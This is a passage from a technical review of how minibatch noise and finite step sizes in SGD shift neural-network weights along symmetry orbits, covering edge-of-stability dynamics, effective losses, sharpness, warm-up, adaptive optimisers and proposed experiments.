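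Ziyin and colleagues also propose that fluctuation inversion and the power-law tail explain the edge of stability, the regime in which the largest curvature of the loss is near 2/η. They argue that the loss stays low there because the fluctuations shrink before training becomes unstable. But full-data gradient descent also reaches this regime, without minibatch noise to shrink the fluctuations.

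## Is the drift caused by minibatch noise or by finite steps?

Full-data gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but it can still move the weights along a symmetry orbit. A run of SGD combines both effects. For a quadratic charge C = ½θᵀAθ, the exact average change in one SGD step is

½η²(∇LᵀA∇L + Tr[ΣA]/S)

The full-gradient term, ∇LᵀA∇L, is present even without minibatch noise, but it vanishes as the full gradient goes to zero. The noise term, Tr[ΣA]/S, remains as long as gradients differ between examples.

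In the two-weight network, these terms give the average fraction of the gap u² − w² that one step removes. At (u, w) = (2, 1), where uw is 2 instead of the ideal 1, the fraction is η²(4 + 12/S). With a batch size of S = 128, the full gradient accounts for 98% of this fraction. On the valley floor, the fraction is 4η²/S and comes entirely from noise.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, calculates how much the gap shrinks before full-data gradient descent reaches the valley floor. For the loss ½(uw − 1)² and a small learning rate a, the total is

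log(h_∞/h_0) ≈ −a ∫ (p − 1)/√(h_0² + 4p²) dp

Here h is the gap, and the integral runs from p = 1 to the initial value of uw. The two-weight network's loss has twice the slope, so a = 2η. From (2, 1) with η = 0.01, the gap falls from 3 to about 2.993 and then stops changing. On the valley floor, minibatch noise with a batch size of 100 shrinks the gap by the same amount in about 600 steps and then keeps shrinking it.

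### Why noise needs finite steps

Ziyin and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that the finite step size is arguably the essential cause of noise balance. Their fixed-point theorem also holds for full-data gradient descent and, on average, for SGD, but not for gradient flow.

Minibatch noise causes no drift without finite steps. Suppose we draw minibatches at random as usual, but replace each SGD step with gradient flow on that minibatch for a time η. The weights still move randomly, because the minibatches have different gradients. But every minibatch loss has the symmetry, so the conserved quantity C never changes. Stochastic gradient flow does have a drift, even though its time is continuous, because under Itô's lemma each random change to the weights counts as a straight step.

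Finite steps cause drift even without noise, but full-data gradient descent can reach the valley floor, where the gradient vanishes and this drift stops, long before it gets to the resting point on its orbit. In SGD, minibatch noise keeps the gradients from vanishing, so the drift can continue. This explains why Ziyin and colleagues find in practice that SGD reaches noise equilibria much more easily than full-data gradient descent does.

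### Neural Mechanics

Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how finite steps, weight decay and momentum change the charges. They started from the difference between one gradient descent step and gradient flow for the same time η. The step moves the weights by −η∇L. Gradient flow moves them by about −η∇L + ½η²∇²L∇L, because the gradient changes along the way. Adding −½η∇²L∇L to the velocity removes the difference, to this order. The result is gradient flow on a modified loss:

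L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

With weight decay that pulls the weights towards zero at the rate λθ, the charges then follow these equations, where g stands for the gradient of the weights in its subscript:

| Charge | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Sum s of softmax biases | −λs |
| Squared norm of weights w before a normalisation layer | −2λ‖w‖² + η‖g_w‖² |
| Balance gap ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² | −2λ(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) + η(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_w‖²) |

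Kunin and colleagues tested the equations on VGG-16, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with η = 0.1 and a batch size of 256. For several strengths of weight decay, they tracked sums of weights in the last layer, channel norms in a normalised version of the network, and differences between the channel norms of neighbouring layers. The normalised network has 12,751 such combinations of weights. The sums decayed exponentially, as predicted. The norms in the normalised network grew steadily without weight decay. The equations also closely matched the differences, which followed complicated paths.

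This close match is good evidence that the symmetries govern a real network, but it doesn't show whether the drift comes from finite steps or minibatch noise. Kunin and colleagues computed the contribution of the gradient norms from minibatch gradients, whose average squared length, ‖∇L‖² + Tr Σ/S, already includes the noise. Without weight decay, a step with minibatch gradient g_B increases a normalised layer's squared norm by exactly η²‖g_B‖², by Pythagoras' theorem, so a close match is expected whichever of the two terms is larger. Using full-data gradients in the same equations would show how much of the growth comes from the noise.

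Without weight decay, neither noise nor finite steps change the sums of last-layer weights, so these sums are a useful control. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and standard momentum β, such a sum oscillates if (1 − √β)² is less than ηλ. Kunin and colleagues used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, so ηλ was 0.0005. The value of (1 − √β)² is 0.0026 for β = 0.9 and 0.000025 for β = 0.99, and they saw an oscillation only at 0.99. It therefore makes sense to check the momentum before attributing an oscillating charge to noise.

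### Full-data training at the edge of stability

The full-gradient term doesn't always fade. When the curvature κ across a valley exceeds 2/η, full-data steps overshoot the valley floor by more each time. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-data training of neural networks drives the largest curvature towards this threshold. The weights then oscillate, while the loss continues to fall over many steps. These oscillations keep the gradient away from zero even without minibatch noise.

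Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis study what this does to the gap h = u² − w² when the loss is ½(uw − y)². They use the central flow, a differential equation for the path of the weights averaged over the oscillations. It adds a force that lowers the curvature in the oscillating direction, and in this model that force always shrinks the gap. If the oscillation has variance v, the gap near the valley floor shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηv per step. The exact one-step identity gives the same rate when the curvature is 2/η.

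The gap can stop shrinking before it reaches zero. On the valley floor, uw = y and the curvature across the valley is u² + w². Since (u² + w²)² = (u² − w²)² + 4u²w², this curvature equals √(h² + 4y²). The weights can settle only if it is at most 2/η, which gives

|h| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²)

For η = 0.5 and y = 1, the bound is 2√3, or about 3.46. The weights at the bound are about 1.93 and 0.52, far from equal. Any point on the valley floor with a smaller gap is also stable, so training that arrives there stays there. SGD with persistent noise would bring the same gap to zero.

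Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis ran three simulations with y = 1 and learning rates of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96. The final gaps equalled the bound, which is about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.58 for these rates.

Hofmann's analysis of the exact updates shows that gradient descent can also end inside the bound. If the weights start on an unstable part of the valley floor with a tiny error in uw, the error grows and changes sign at each step. Each swing shrinks the gap, which lowers the curvature, until the valley is stable again and the error dies out. Some error remains when the curvature falls below the threshold, so the gap keeps shrinking for a while. With y = 1 and η = 0.9, Hofmann's approximation predicts that a gap of 1.2 falls to about 0.8. The central flow misses this overshoot because it holds the curvature at exactly 2/η during the oscillation. Even so, the approximation implies that for learning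 rates between about 0.64 and 1, a single burst of oscillation cannot bring the weights all the way to balance.

For η above 1, no point on the valley floor is stable. At η = 1.1, uw can alternate between about 0.66 and 1.25 forever. If the weights are already close to balance, the gap then shrinks by 20% every two steps. Finite steps alone can balance the weights completely, but here only because the network never converges to the right answer.

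### Larger networks without noise

In a linear network, some parts of the learned function can oscillate while others settle. Suppose a two-layer network has a target that stretches one axis by a factor of 2 and shrinks another by half. If the layers start out aligned with these axes, each axis behaves like a separate two-weight network. Hofmann's stability threshold for an axis with factor s is a step size of η = 1/s, which is 0.5 for the stretched axis and 2 for the other. At η = 0.55, the weights for the stretched axis oscillate and become balanced, while the weights for the other axis settle with whatever imbalance remains.

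*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes similar oscillations in a three-layer factorisation. The training loss falls in jumps as the weights pass saddle points, then fluctuates because the layers' singular values oscillate. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) studied convergence and balancing in matrix factorisation with large learning rates.

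Finite steps don't always move the weights toward balance. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights w = (1, 0) and one outgoing weight u = 1, and the loss is ½‖uw − (1, 1)‖². The gradient for u is zero, and the gradient for w is (0, −1). A full-data step therefore changes w to (1, η) and leaves u at 1, so the gap u² − ‖w‖² goes from 0 to −η². In Hofmann's general rule for this model, the part of the error along w shrinks the gap, as in the two-weight network, but the part at right angles to w lengthens w.

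Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found drifts in both directions for individual neurons in a ReLU network with three hidden neurons. Their formula predicted the size and sign of each drift as long as no neuron switched on or off during an oscillation. In the longer runs, this condition failed within ten steps. In a linear network with two hidden neurons and three independent charges, the oscillations changed all three charges, although only one direction had reached the curvature threshold.

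### How full-data drift depends on the learning rate

In *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, Medeiros (2026) measured the total change in the balance between whole layers under full-data training. Most experiments used two-layer networks trained to classify 200 examples from a mixture of five Gaussians. The total drift grew roughly like η^1.16. In other experiments, the exponent rose from 1.07 with two layers to 1.72 with eight.

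Each step contributes a drift proportional to η², so an exponent near 1 may seem odd. The reason is that a higher learning rate makes the gradient vanish sooner. If the error in a direction with curvature κ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηκ per step, the sum of the squared errors over N steps is proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηκ)^(2N)) / (ηκ(2 − ηκ))

In a run too short to converge, this sum is about N, so the drift grows like η². In a converged run with small steps it is about 1/(2ηκ), so the drift grows like η. Medeiros fits a weighted sum of such terms to the measurements and reports errors of 14–27% for ReLU networks.

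The derivation of the weights in this sum is less convincing. Medeiros argues that finite steps unbalance layers that start out balanced. But the derivation assumes that a linear network splits into separate pairs of weights. In that case, each step multiplies each gap by a number, so a gap of zero would stay at zero.

Medeiros also reports that the drift was 5,500 times larger at the edge of stability. Under the power law with exponent 1.16, a learning rate about 1,700 times higher would increase the drift by the same factor, so this number alone does not show that anything special happens at the edge. The cause of a drift cannot be identified from its exponent either, because noise acting for a fixed number of steps and full-data training that has not converged both give a drift proportional to η².

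### When noise feeds the full-gradient term

The formula for one step separates the noise term from the full-gradient term at given weights, but over many steps noise also affects the full-gradient term. The noise pushes the weights off the valley floor, so ∇L fluctuates around zero instead of vanishing.

Hofmann's model with noisy targets shows how much this matters. The loss at each step is ½(uw − 1 − ξ)², where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ². Unlike minibatch noise, this noise cannot vanish when the network fits the training data. Near balance and for learning rates a below 1, the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate of about

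a²σ²/(1 − a) per step

We can split this rate using the variance of uw, which settles at about aσ²/(1 − a). The noise in the target contributes a²σ², and the displacement of uw from 1 contributes a³σ²/(1 − a), which is a fraction a of the total. This second contribution, the full-gradient term, accounts for 10% of the drift at a = 0.1 and half of it at a = 0.5. However, both contributions would vanish without the noise. Stochastic gradient flow gives a rate of a²σ² for small noise, so it underestimates the drift by half at a = 0.5.

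The formula breaks down as a approaches 1, the edge of stability at balance. There, Hofmann predicts a rate of about 0.68σ per step, proportional to the standard deviation of the noise rather than its variance. If minibatch noise behaves the same way, a batch four times as large would halve the drift at the edge but quarter it at small learning rates. The prediction relies on a diffusion approximation that Hofmann does not prove for the original updates. In simulations near the edge, the measured rate was 35% higher than predicted at σ = 0.08 but within about 1% at σ = 0.01.

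### One effective loss for both causes

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, put finite steps and noise into a single effective loss. They apply the correction that Kunin and colleagues used for full-data steps to each minibatch and then average:

F = L + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4)(‖∇L‖² + Tr Σ/S)

The expression in the last brackets is the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. The researchers call this penalty an entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force, by analogy with thermodynamics. L is constant along an orbit, so without weight decay the weights move towards smaller minibatch gradients. The resulting drift is exactly the average change in C given at the start of this section, divided by η to express it per unit of time.

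At a minimum of F, the gradients satisfy

η E[g_BᵀA g_B] = 4γ θᵀAθ

For a ReLU neuron without weight decay, this means that the minibatch gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights have equal average squared length. Where ∇L is zero, this condition is the same as noise equilibrium.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that the penalty breaks every continuous symmetry that can change the norm of the weights. Rotations can survive because they don't change the length of the gradient. This fits with linear networks, where rotations of the hidden neurons have no charge and the noise doesn't determine them. Swaps of neurons survive too. For optimisers such as Adam, which use a different learning rate for each weight, the penalty can break rotations as well.

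At a small learning rate, a training run can end before noise has noticeably changed the gap, so the conservation law remains a good approximation. They therefore go too far in concluding that explanations of SGD based on conservation laws are questionable and can hold only in the toy setting of an infinitesimal learning rate.

In one experiment, Ziyin and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lower the learning rate η after 100 and 150 epochs. At the first drop, the squared gradient rises. The effective loss predicts this because its gradient penalty is proportional to η. They write that only this loss can explain the rise, but the edge of stability could also explain it. A lower learning rate raises the limit 2/η on the curvature, so the weights can move into sharper regions with larger gradients. The experiment also does not separate the two parts of the penalty.

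The formula for F is also accurate only for small steps. In a valley with ηκ = 2.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the floor by −1.1, so the iterates move away. Gradient flow on F would multiply the distance by about 0.01 over the same time. The effective loss therefore does not capture the oscillations that shrink the gap at the edge of stability. Ziyin and colleagues derive a further term of order η² that favours flatter regions, but leave it out of their analysis.

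### An experiment that separates the causes

Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate can separate the two terms, but changing the learning rate cannot, because at given weights both are proportional to η².

An experimenter can separate the two effects at any point in training by saving the weights and measuring the average change in C over many single steps from those weights, for several batch sizes S. A plot of the average change against 1/S should be a straight line. Its value at 1/S = 0 is the contribution of the full gradient, and its slope measures the noise. For the two-weight network at (2, 1), the line for the fraction of the gap removed starts at 4η² and rises to 16η² at S = 1. If no minibatch contains the same example twice, the horizontal axis should be 1/S − 1/n for a large data set of n examples, so that the noise is zero when the batch is the whole data set.

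A longer experiment can show whether the drift continues after the full gradient has vanished:

1. Train on the full data with a small learning rate until ∇L is negligible, and check that C has stopped changing.
2. Switch to minibatches without changing the learning rate.
3. If C starts to drift again, minibatch noise is responsible. A larger batch should slow the drift in proportion.

If C keeps changing in step 1, the network may be at the edge of stability, which the experimenter can check by comparing the largest curvature with 2/η. If C doesn't change in step 3, the network may fit every example perfectly, or the weights may already be at noise equilibrium. The learning rate should be well below the edge, because otherwise much of the drift in step 3 would come from the full-gradient term, even though noise causes it.

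The matrix-factorisation experiments by Ziyin and colleagues come close to this test. Only SGD ended near the predicted balance, so finite steps alone were not enough to produce it. No one has made this comparison for the small language model in which Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the charges. Repeating that run with larger batches, but with the same initial weights and learning rate of 0.01, would show how much of the drift came from noise.

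In some networks, the direction of the drift can also show whether minibatch noise or finite steps caused it. One example is the neuron with four inputs and one output whose target is 8x₁ plus noise, started with equal norms and with w pointing along the first input. On the full data, u and the first entry of w receive the same update at every step, so the norms stay equal at any learning rate. Minibatch noise moves the weights towards u = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4. The test requires w to start along the first input, because otherwise finite steps on the full data can lengthen w too.

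## Does the drift matter if the network's outputs stay the same?

Moving along a symmetry orbit changes none of a network's predictions. If someone took a trained network and moved its weights from one end of an orbit to the other, its accuracy on new inputs would stay the same. The drift therefore cannot by itself make a network generalise better or worse. (Collapse onto identical or dead neurons is different, because it restricts what the network can compute.)

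The drift matters during training because the network's position on the orbit affects the curvature of the loss and the size of the gradients, and therefore where later steps lead. Once training has finished, the drift no longer matters if the outputs are the same.

### Same predictions, different next steps

The two-weight network computes the same function at every point on the valley floor. But the curvature across the valley is 2(u² + w²), so the largest stable learning rate for full-data gradient descent varies along the floor.

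| Weights (u, w) | Curvature across the valley | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.5 |
| (2, ½) | 8.5 | 0.24 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200 | 0.01 |

The position also determines how fast the network learns something new. Under gradient flow, the product uw changes at a rate of u² + w² times the slope of the loss with respect to uw. If the target changes, the network at (10, 0.1) therefore initially responds 50 times faster than the one at (1, 1).

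With more than one neuron, these differences in speed can change the function that the network learns. Suppose a network computes u₁w₁x₁ + u₂w₂x₂ and both products uᵢwᵢ are 1. It is then trained only on the input (1, 1) with target 3, so the products must add up to 3. If both neurons start with weights (u, w) = (1, 1), gradient flow raises each product to 1.5. If the second neuron starts with weights (2, ½) instead, its product grows faster, and the products end at about 1.34 and 1.66. For the input (1, 0), the first network now predicts 1.5 and the second about 1.34, although they made identical predictions before this training.

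*Same Function, Different Trajectory* tests this on a language model with 123.8 million parameters. The experiment paused training, multiplied one matrix in each linked pair by a constant, divided the other by the same constant, and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than in an unedited run. Periodically rescaling the pairs to equal norms brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unedited run.

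This is good evidence that the position on an orbit can affect later learning. However, without an imposed imbalance, the same rebalancing barely changed perplexity. Ordinary training had apparently not moved these models to a position where the balance of the norms mattered much.

### Does SGD prefer flat solutions?

The sharpness of a minimum, meaning how strongly the loss curves there, cannot alone determine how well a network generalises, because rescaling symmetries connect flat solutions to sharp ones that make the same predictions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) credits Dinh, Pascanu, Bengio and Bengio with showing in 2017 that these symmetries lead to arbitrarily sharp solutions. This casts doubt on many researchers' belief that SGD generalises well because it prefers flat minima.

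SGD doesn't always lead to flat solutions either. In their 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They report that SGD reached sharper solutions on some data and flatter ones on other data, and conclude that SGD and sharpness have no causal relationship.

The experiment they cite doesn't show this. It used the network with 100 inputs of variances φ and 2 − φ, and the noise in the targets had the same variance in every output. On the valley floor, the total gradient noise is then proportional to the sharpness, so minimising the noise leads to the flattest solution. The final sharpness still depends on φ, because the flattest solution is sharper for some data than for others. By Xu and colleagues' formula, its sharpness is about 15% lower at φ = 0.1 than at φ = 1.

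Whether sharpness rises or falls during training can also depend on the starting point rather than on a general tendency toward flat or sharp solutions. If training always ends at the same sharpness, then sharpness rises from a flatter start and falls from a sharper one. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the final sharpness with the lowest sharpness among solutions that fit the data equally well, rather than with the initial sharpness.

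In deep linear networks, SGD provably prefers the flattest solution if and only if the noise in the targets is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. The proof assumes that, in the limit of a small learning rate, SGD minimises gradient noise among the best solutions. It therefore covers where training ends but not how long it takes.

In the network that reproduces two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, with noise of variance 0.4 in one output and 1.6 in the other, the sharpness at the noise equilibrium is about 17.1. The flattest solution, in which all the squared weights are 1, has a sharpness of 16. If the noise variances are 0.02 and 1.98, the sharpness at the noise equilibrium is about 37, while the flattest solution still has 16. A large outgoing weight to the less noisy output adds a lot of curvature but little gradient noise, so the weight can stay large under SGD.

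Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. The more unequal the noise was across outputs, the sharper the trained network was. In another experiment, switching from SGD to full-data gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which suggests that minibatch noise caused it. Unlike the 2024 experiment, these results contradict the idea that SGD generally tends to lead to flatness.

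### Can the drift explain learning-rate warm-up?

Practitioners often start training with a low learning rate and raise it over the first few thousand steps, because starting at the full rate can make training diverge. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that during this warm-up, minibatch noise moves the weights to a flatter region where a higher learning rate is stable.

They demonstrate this on a rank-1 matrix factorisation, which learns a matrix as the product of a column and a row. SGD diverged when started at a learning rate of 0.008, but it remained stable at that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001. The sharpness fell during those 5,000 steps, whereas under full-data gradient descent it rose slightly.

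The benefit depends on how the weights start. Consider a linear network that reproduces uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, with equal noise in every output. If each weight starts with variance one over the number of inputs to its layer, their formulas make the initial sharpness

(d + dₓ) / (2 min(d, dₓ))

times the final sharpness, where d is the number of hidden neurons and dₓ the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the sharpness falls by a factor of about 50. With equally many inputs and hidden neurons, it ends where it began.

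In practice, warm-up may be too short for this explanation to work. The drift per step is proportional to η², so a linear warm-up produces a third of the drift of the same number of steps at the full rate. In the two-weight network with Var(g) = 4 and a batch size of 128, a 2,000-step warm-up closes about 19% of the gap if the learning rate rises to 0.1, and about 0.002% if it rises to 0.001.

Warm-up also helps without minibatch noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full data set at every step and still needed a gentle warm-up to keep training stable. So noise balance is at most one of several reasons warm-up works. The factorisation experiment shows that it can be enough on its own in a small model, where the drift has time to act.

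### Hidden representations

A linear network can also compute the same outputs from very different hidden values. At noise equilibrium, the covariance of the hidden values is proportional to the covariance of the errors passed back from the output.

Ziyin and colleagues tested whether this also holds in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce 40 Gaussian inputs, with noise of variance 5 in the first target and variance 1 in the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the two matrices in the condition looked very similar, whereas full-data gradient descent produced dissimilar matrices. SGD also produced similar pairs in networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU and swish activations.

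This is surprising, because none of these networks has the full mixing symmetry that the theory assumes. The agreement suggests that the prediction applies beyond linear networks. But reproducing the input is a linear task, so the networks may have behaved almost linearly. The comparison also relies on pictures of the matrices rather than a measure of the error. We can't tell from this comparison whether the condition holds in a network that has to learn a strongly nonlinear function.

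In deeper networks, the noise also affects how the layers divide up the work. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies networks that learn to return their input unchanged, which a stack of layers can do in many ways. If SGD minimises the average squared length of the minibatch gradient among these solutions, the gradients G of neighbouring layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 must satisfy

E[G_{ℓ+1}ᵀG_{ℓ+1}] = E[G_ℓG_ℓᵀ]

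All layers then have the same average squared gradient.

These differences matter for interpreting a network's hidden values or comparing them between networks. They don't show that the SGD-trained network makes better predictions.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

If a small extra term in the loss breaks a symmetry, the weights settle where its pull along the orbit balances the push from the noise. When the noise is weak, this is near the minimum θ* of the full loss. For a quadratic charge C = ½θᵀAθ, the formulas in the 2024 paper on noise equilibria give

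C ≈ C* + T Tr[Σ(θ*)A] / (2κ)

Here C* is the charge at θ*, and κ is the extra term's curvature in the direction the weights move. The formula applies when this direction is an eigenvector of the extra term's Hessian. The shift is largest in nearly flat directions.

For stronger noise, the resting point lies between the minimum and the noise equilibrium. We can see this by adding the term 0.02(u² − w² − 3)² to the loss of the two-weight network. The full loss is then lowest where uw = 1 and the gap u² − w² is 3, while noise alone would bring the gap to zero. If we ignore fluctuations in uw, the gap h settles at

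h = 3r/(r + T), with r = 0.04(u² + w²)

At T = 0.01, the gap is about 2.80, and the weak-noise formula gives 2.79. At T = 0.1, the gap is 1.5, exactly halfway between the two points. The weak-noise formula gives 0.92, so it is no longer accurate.

Modern transformers still have many exact symmetries, including some outside their attention layers. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, rescaling the matrices before and after a GELU activation changes the function, but many recent models use SwiGLU layers instead. These layers pass one linear function of the input through a nonlinearity, then multiply the result by a second linear function. Scaling the second function up and the output matrix down by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged.

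A good fit to the training data weakens the drift even if the symmetry is exact. In the two-weight network with y = x, started from (2, 1) with T = 0.01, minibatch noise closes only about 0.5% of the gap before the noise disappears. Ziyin and colleagues note that a resting point still exists while training is incomplete, but the network may fit the data long before the weights reach it.

### Adaptive optimisers

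Most language models are trained with AdamW or similar methods, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The rescaled gradient is generally not perpendicular to the orbit, so these methods can move the weights along the orbit even with infinitely small steps and no noise.

SignSGD keeps u − w constant in the two-weight network when both weights are positive. Starting from (2, 1), the weights end at about (1.62, 0.62), and the gap u² − w² shrinks from 3 to 2.24. So in a run with an adaptive optimiser, a changing gap is not evidence of minibatch noise.

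Adaptive methods also don't remove the effect of position on later learning. If we multiply a matrix by c and divide its partner by c, the matrix's gradient becomes c times smaller. But for the network to keep computing the same function as an unscaled copy, the update to this matrix would have to be c times larger. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that no standard optimiser, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion, scales its update this way when both copies use the same learning rate.

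For example, take a model with output ab and loss (ab)²/2. Its output is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). One Adam step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.1, so the outputs become 0.81 and 0. With plain gradient descent, they become 0.81 and −8.99. Adam is less sensitive to the imbalance here, but the two networks' outputs still differ after one step.

The drift law for SGD therefore doesn't apply directly to most language models. Yang and Ziyin also note that their symmetry results don't yet account for the details of the optimiser.

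### Does minibatch noise improve performance?

Even if position on the orbit matters, the noise that moves the weights along it may not improve the final network. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues asked whether training needs random minibatches at all. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, first with ordinary SGD and then with the full data at every step:

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
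|---|---|---|
| SGD with a batch size of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full data, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full data, longer training and gentler warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |

With a stronger version of the penalty, accuracy reached 95.68%, practically the same as with SGD. The researchers still altered the images at random in these runs, but they also reached 95.11% without any randomness during training, on a fixed data set with ten altered copies of each image. Good accuracy on this task evidently doesn't require random minibatches.

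This doesn't show that the drift is unnecessary, because the penalty pushes the weights along symmetry orbits in much the same way as minibatch noise, only without the randomness. Geiping and colleagues divided the data into fixed blocks and penalised the average squared length of the blocks' gradients. The effective loss that describes SGD's average drift contains a penalty of the same form. At the doubled learning rate, adding the penalty raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, from 93.75%. But the penalty also moves the weights between orbits, so the gain can't be attributed to the drift along them.

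Large language models typically train on most of their text only once, and minibatch noise seems to help less in that setting. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes for two image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. When the models trained repeatedly on a limited data set, those with smaller batches eventually did better. When they trained on fresh data, or on ImageNet for only ten passes, larger batches gave better results after the same number of steps, and the only advantage of small batches was that each step took less computation.

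Vyas and colleagues also changed the batch size partway through training. When they raised GPT-2's batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, the loss quickly dropped, then followed nearly the same curve as a run that used the larger batch throughout, though shifted in time. An image classifier behaved similarly. After the switch, its predictions differed from those of a low-noise network about as much as two low-noise networks' predictions differed from each other.

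If the noisy phase had moved the weights to a much worse or better position on their orbits, the later curves should have differed. The result therefore suggests that any such movement had little effect on learning. It doesn't show that the weights were similar. Vyas and colleagues say a simple version of their claim fails for the weights, partly because of permutation symmetries. The experiment also trained GPT-2 with Adam, and for only a few thousand steps, so it provides little evidence about SGD's slow drift over a long run.

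These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise balance explains why SGD generalises well. In single-pass training, the network cannot fit every example, so the noise persists and the drift can continue. Yet small batches brought no benefit there, except that each step took less computation. They improved results in repeated training on limited data, where the noise can fade as the network fits the examples. That improvement may come from the drift early in training, but it may equally come from effects of noise unrelated to symmetry.

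More recent work suggests that noise matters for the choice of optimiser. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) finds that plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay, becomes competitive for language models when batches are very small. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2-sized models trained with small batches, carefully tuned momentum and a limit on gradient length. It argues that gradient noise is central to the gap between Adam and SGD. These results are compatible with the findings of Vyas and colleagues, because noise can affect how efficiently an optimiser learns without leading it to a better kind of solution.

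### Has anyone tested noise balance in transformers?

No one seems to have published a test of whether linked matrices in a transformer, such as the queries and keys, reach the balance of gradient noise that the theory predicts. The transformer experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest, but they measure sharpness, which is only an indirect sign of balance. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) trained a small transformer with AdamW and counted nearly identical neurons. The count rose with the noise in the targets, but this result concerns permutation symmetry rather than the balance between linked matrices.

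A direct test looks feasible because plain SGD can train language models with small batches, which also strengthen the noise and would make the drift easier to see. Until someone runs one, the evidence for noise balance comes mainly from linear networks and small nonlinear ones trained on simple tasks. These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't measure how much of its effect remains in a large model after a training run of ordinary length.
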